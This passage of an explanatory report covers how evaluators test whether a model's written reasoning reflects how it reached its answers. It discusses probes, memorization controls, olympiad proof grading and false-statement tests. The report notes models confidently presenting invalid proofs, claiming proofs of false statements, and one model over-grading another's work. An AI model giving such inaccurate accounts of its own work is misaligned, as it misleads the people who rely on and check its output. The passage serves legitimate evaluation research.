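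On their logic puzzles, the first probe was right 96.6 percent of the time for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 23.4 percent by guessing, and the second was right 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent. In a follow-up experiment, they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the other candidate next in 70.0 percent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent.

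The result reversed when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 62.8 points and the next-mention probe by 23.0. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 40.2 points above its baseline, so upcoming mentions can't easily explain all the early readings on MMLU.

Han and colleagues tried to find out whether the model, the task or the probe caused the difference, but some of their probes failed to train. The difference may have arisen because their puzzles gave the model nothing to recall and no answer that looked likely from the start, so there was no early answer to find. They conclude only that being able to read an answer from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model has decided on it. An evaluator who uses a probe should therefore train a second one on the next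 mention and check that the first still predicts the final answer where the two differ. This objection applies less to the tool-call probes, which took readings before the model had written anything.

### Old and new versions of the same problem

Truncation is more informative when the evaluator uses matched questions that differ in whether the model could have memorized the answer. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems known to be in two models' training data and made copies with new wording and numbers but the same solution method. They then made the models answer without reasoning. As a control, they repeated the process with GSM1K, a set of school problems published after both models' cutoffs.

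| Problems | Model | Original | Copy with new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, in training data | DeepSeek-Math | 37.3% | 20.4% |
| MATH, in training data | Qwen2.5-Math | 49.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM1K, after the cutoff | DeepSeek-Math | 16.0% | 18.3% |
| GSM1K, after the cutoff | Qwen2.5-Math | 23.3% | 22.2% |

The models did much better on the originals than on the copies only when the originals had been in their training data. Human reviewers judged most of the copies they checked to be as hard as the originals, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. The scores on the copies show how often a model can reach the answer without writing anything down and without having memorized it.

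When Qwen2.5-Math could reason through another set of problems from its training data, it got 95.8 percent of the originals and 96.2 percent of the copies right. These scores gave no sign of memorization. They also don't show that the model ignored its reasoning on the originals, since it could evidently solve the copies. On some problems, it could reach the answer either by reasoning or from memory.

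Researchers don't appear to have run this kind of experiment on news events. An evaluator could run one by pairing events of the same type from before and after the model's training cutoff and giving the model the evidence it needs to work out each outcome. Both sets should use the same question form, because a difference in form can by itself affect the comparison.

For the Eastmere election, the evidence could be the vote count in each district:

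| District | Lindqvist | Ruiz |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1,210 | 1,340 |
| Center | 940 | 1,020 |
| South | 1,505 | 1,180 |
| Total (not shown to the model) | 3,655 | 3,540 |

Ruiz is the incumbent and won two of the three districts, so a quick guess would favor Ruiz. Adding up the votes gives Lindqvist. The evaluator would collect many such elections and force an answer at several points in the reasoning. The results might look like this, with invented percentages of forced answers that were right:

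| Reasoning kept | Old elections, incumbent lost | New elections, incumbent lost | New elections, incumbent won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% | 90% |
| Half | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| All | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The first two columns differ mainly in whether the model could remember the winner, so the 60-point gap at the start suggests recall. The 90 percent in the last column probably comes from a prior that incumbents win, because the model is right only 10 percent of the time when the incumbent lost. The middle column is the best evidence that the reasoning mattered, since the model starts with the wrong answer and corrects it as it works through the counts.

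If the model were right 80 percent of the time at the start in the middle column, it would probably have added up the votes without writing the sums. Its written reasoning would be unnecessary, but its answer wouldn't be a guess. The evaluator could confirm this by changing Lindqvist's count in the South from 1,505 to 1,305, which makes Ruiz the winner, and asking again in a new conversation. If the model uses the counts, its answer should change.

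### Proofs on newly set problems

Unlike a final answer, a complete proof is very rarely right by luck. Mathematics contests therefore offer another test, since each one has new problems and graders mark the whole argument. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each problem is worth seven points. Under the grading guide in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a solution must be complete and rigorous to earn all seven. Minor errors or small gaps reduce the score to six, and a solution that leaves a major part unproved scores lower still.

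In March 2025, models did very badly on such a test. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave them the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and the models confidently presented invalid proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model released before the contest scored just under 5 percent. Dekoninck and colleagues repeated the test with USAMO 2026, and people reviewed every grade. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 percent, but OpenAI released it after the contest, so it could have seen the problems.

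The December 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates was a cleaner test. Dekoninck and colleagues ran models that were already available when the organizers supplied the problems, and the official graders marked the solutions. A DeepSeek model, run in software that made it check and revise its proofs, scored 86 percent, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

In July 2026, models solved all six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the problems, which came out after all five models' training cutoffs. The graders gave no credit for a proof that was missing an essential step. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem, while less capable models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs as agents. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному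 конкурсі* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, also announced perfect scores. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores.

Evaluators shouldn't leave the grading to a single model. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's USAMO proofs 66.1 percent, 19 percentage points more than the final human-reviewed score, while GPT-5.4 matched the human-reviewed score exactly. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), two automated verifiers gave a system's IMO solutions about 32 of 42 points, and the official graders gave them 30.

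A model's proof is its stated reasoning, and a reader can check that it supports the conclusion, even though a valid proof doesn't show how the model found it and graders ignore abandoned attempts.

A model may solve a new problem with a familiar method. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen three school problems of one type with a model that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may complete a pattern from something like "muscle memory." This difference matters for measuring how inventive a model is, but it matters less for testing whether the model did the work it describes. Adding up votes is a familiar method, for example, but the result depends on the counts the model is given. To apply a known method correctly, a model has to fit it to the details of the new problem, which it doesn't do when it guesses a plausible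 answer.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask the model to try to prove a false statement that looks provable. Dekoninck and colleagues do this with mathematical claims in BrokenArXiv. The first editions altered true results from recent papers, and newer ones use earlier claims that recent papers have disproved. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so nobody has to find the faulty step. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91.

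Other models were less reliable. A model that always said it couldn't find a proof would score 66.7 percent on BrokenArXiv, but Gemini 4 Argon scored between 39.8 and 54.2 percent on the last three editions. In a companion test that asks for final answers to research questions, GPT-6 Astra got 13 wrong, but it presented all 13 as guesses and didn't claim to have derived them.
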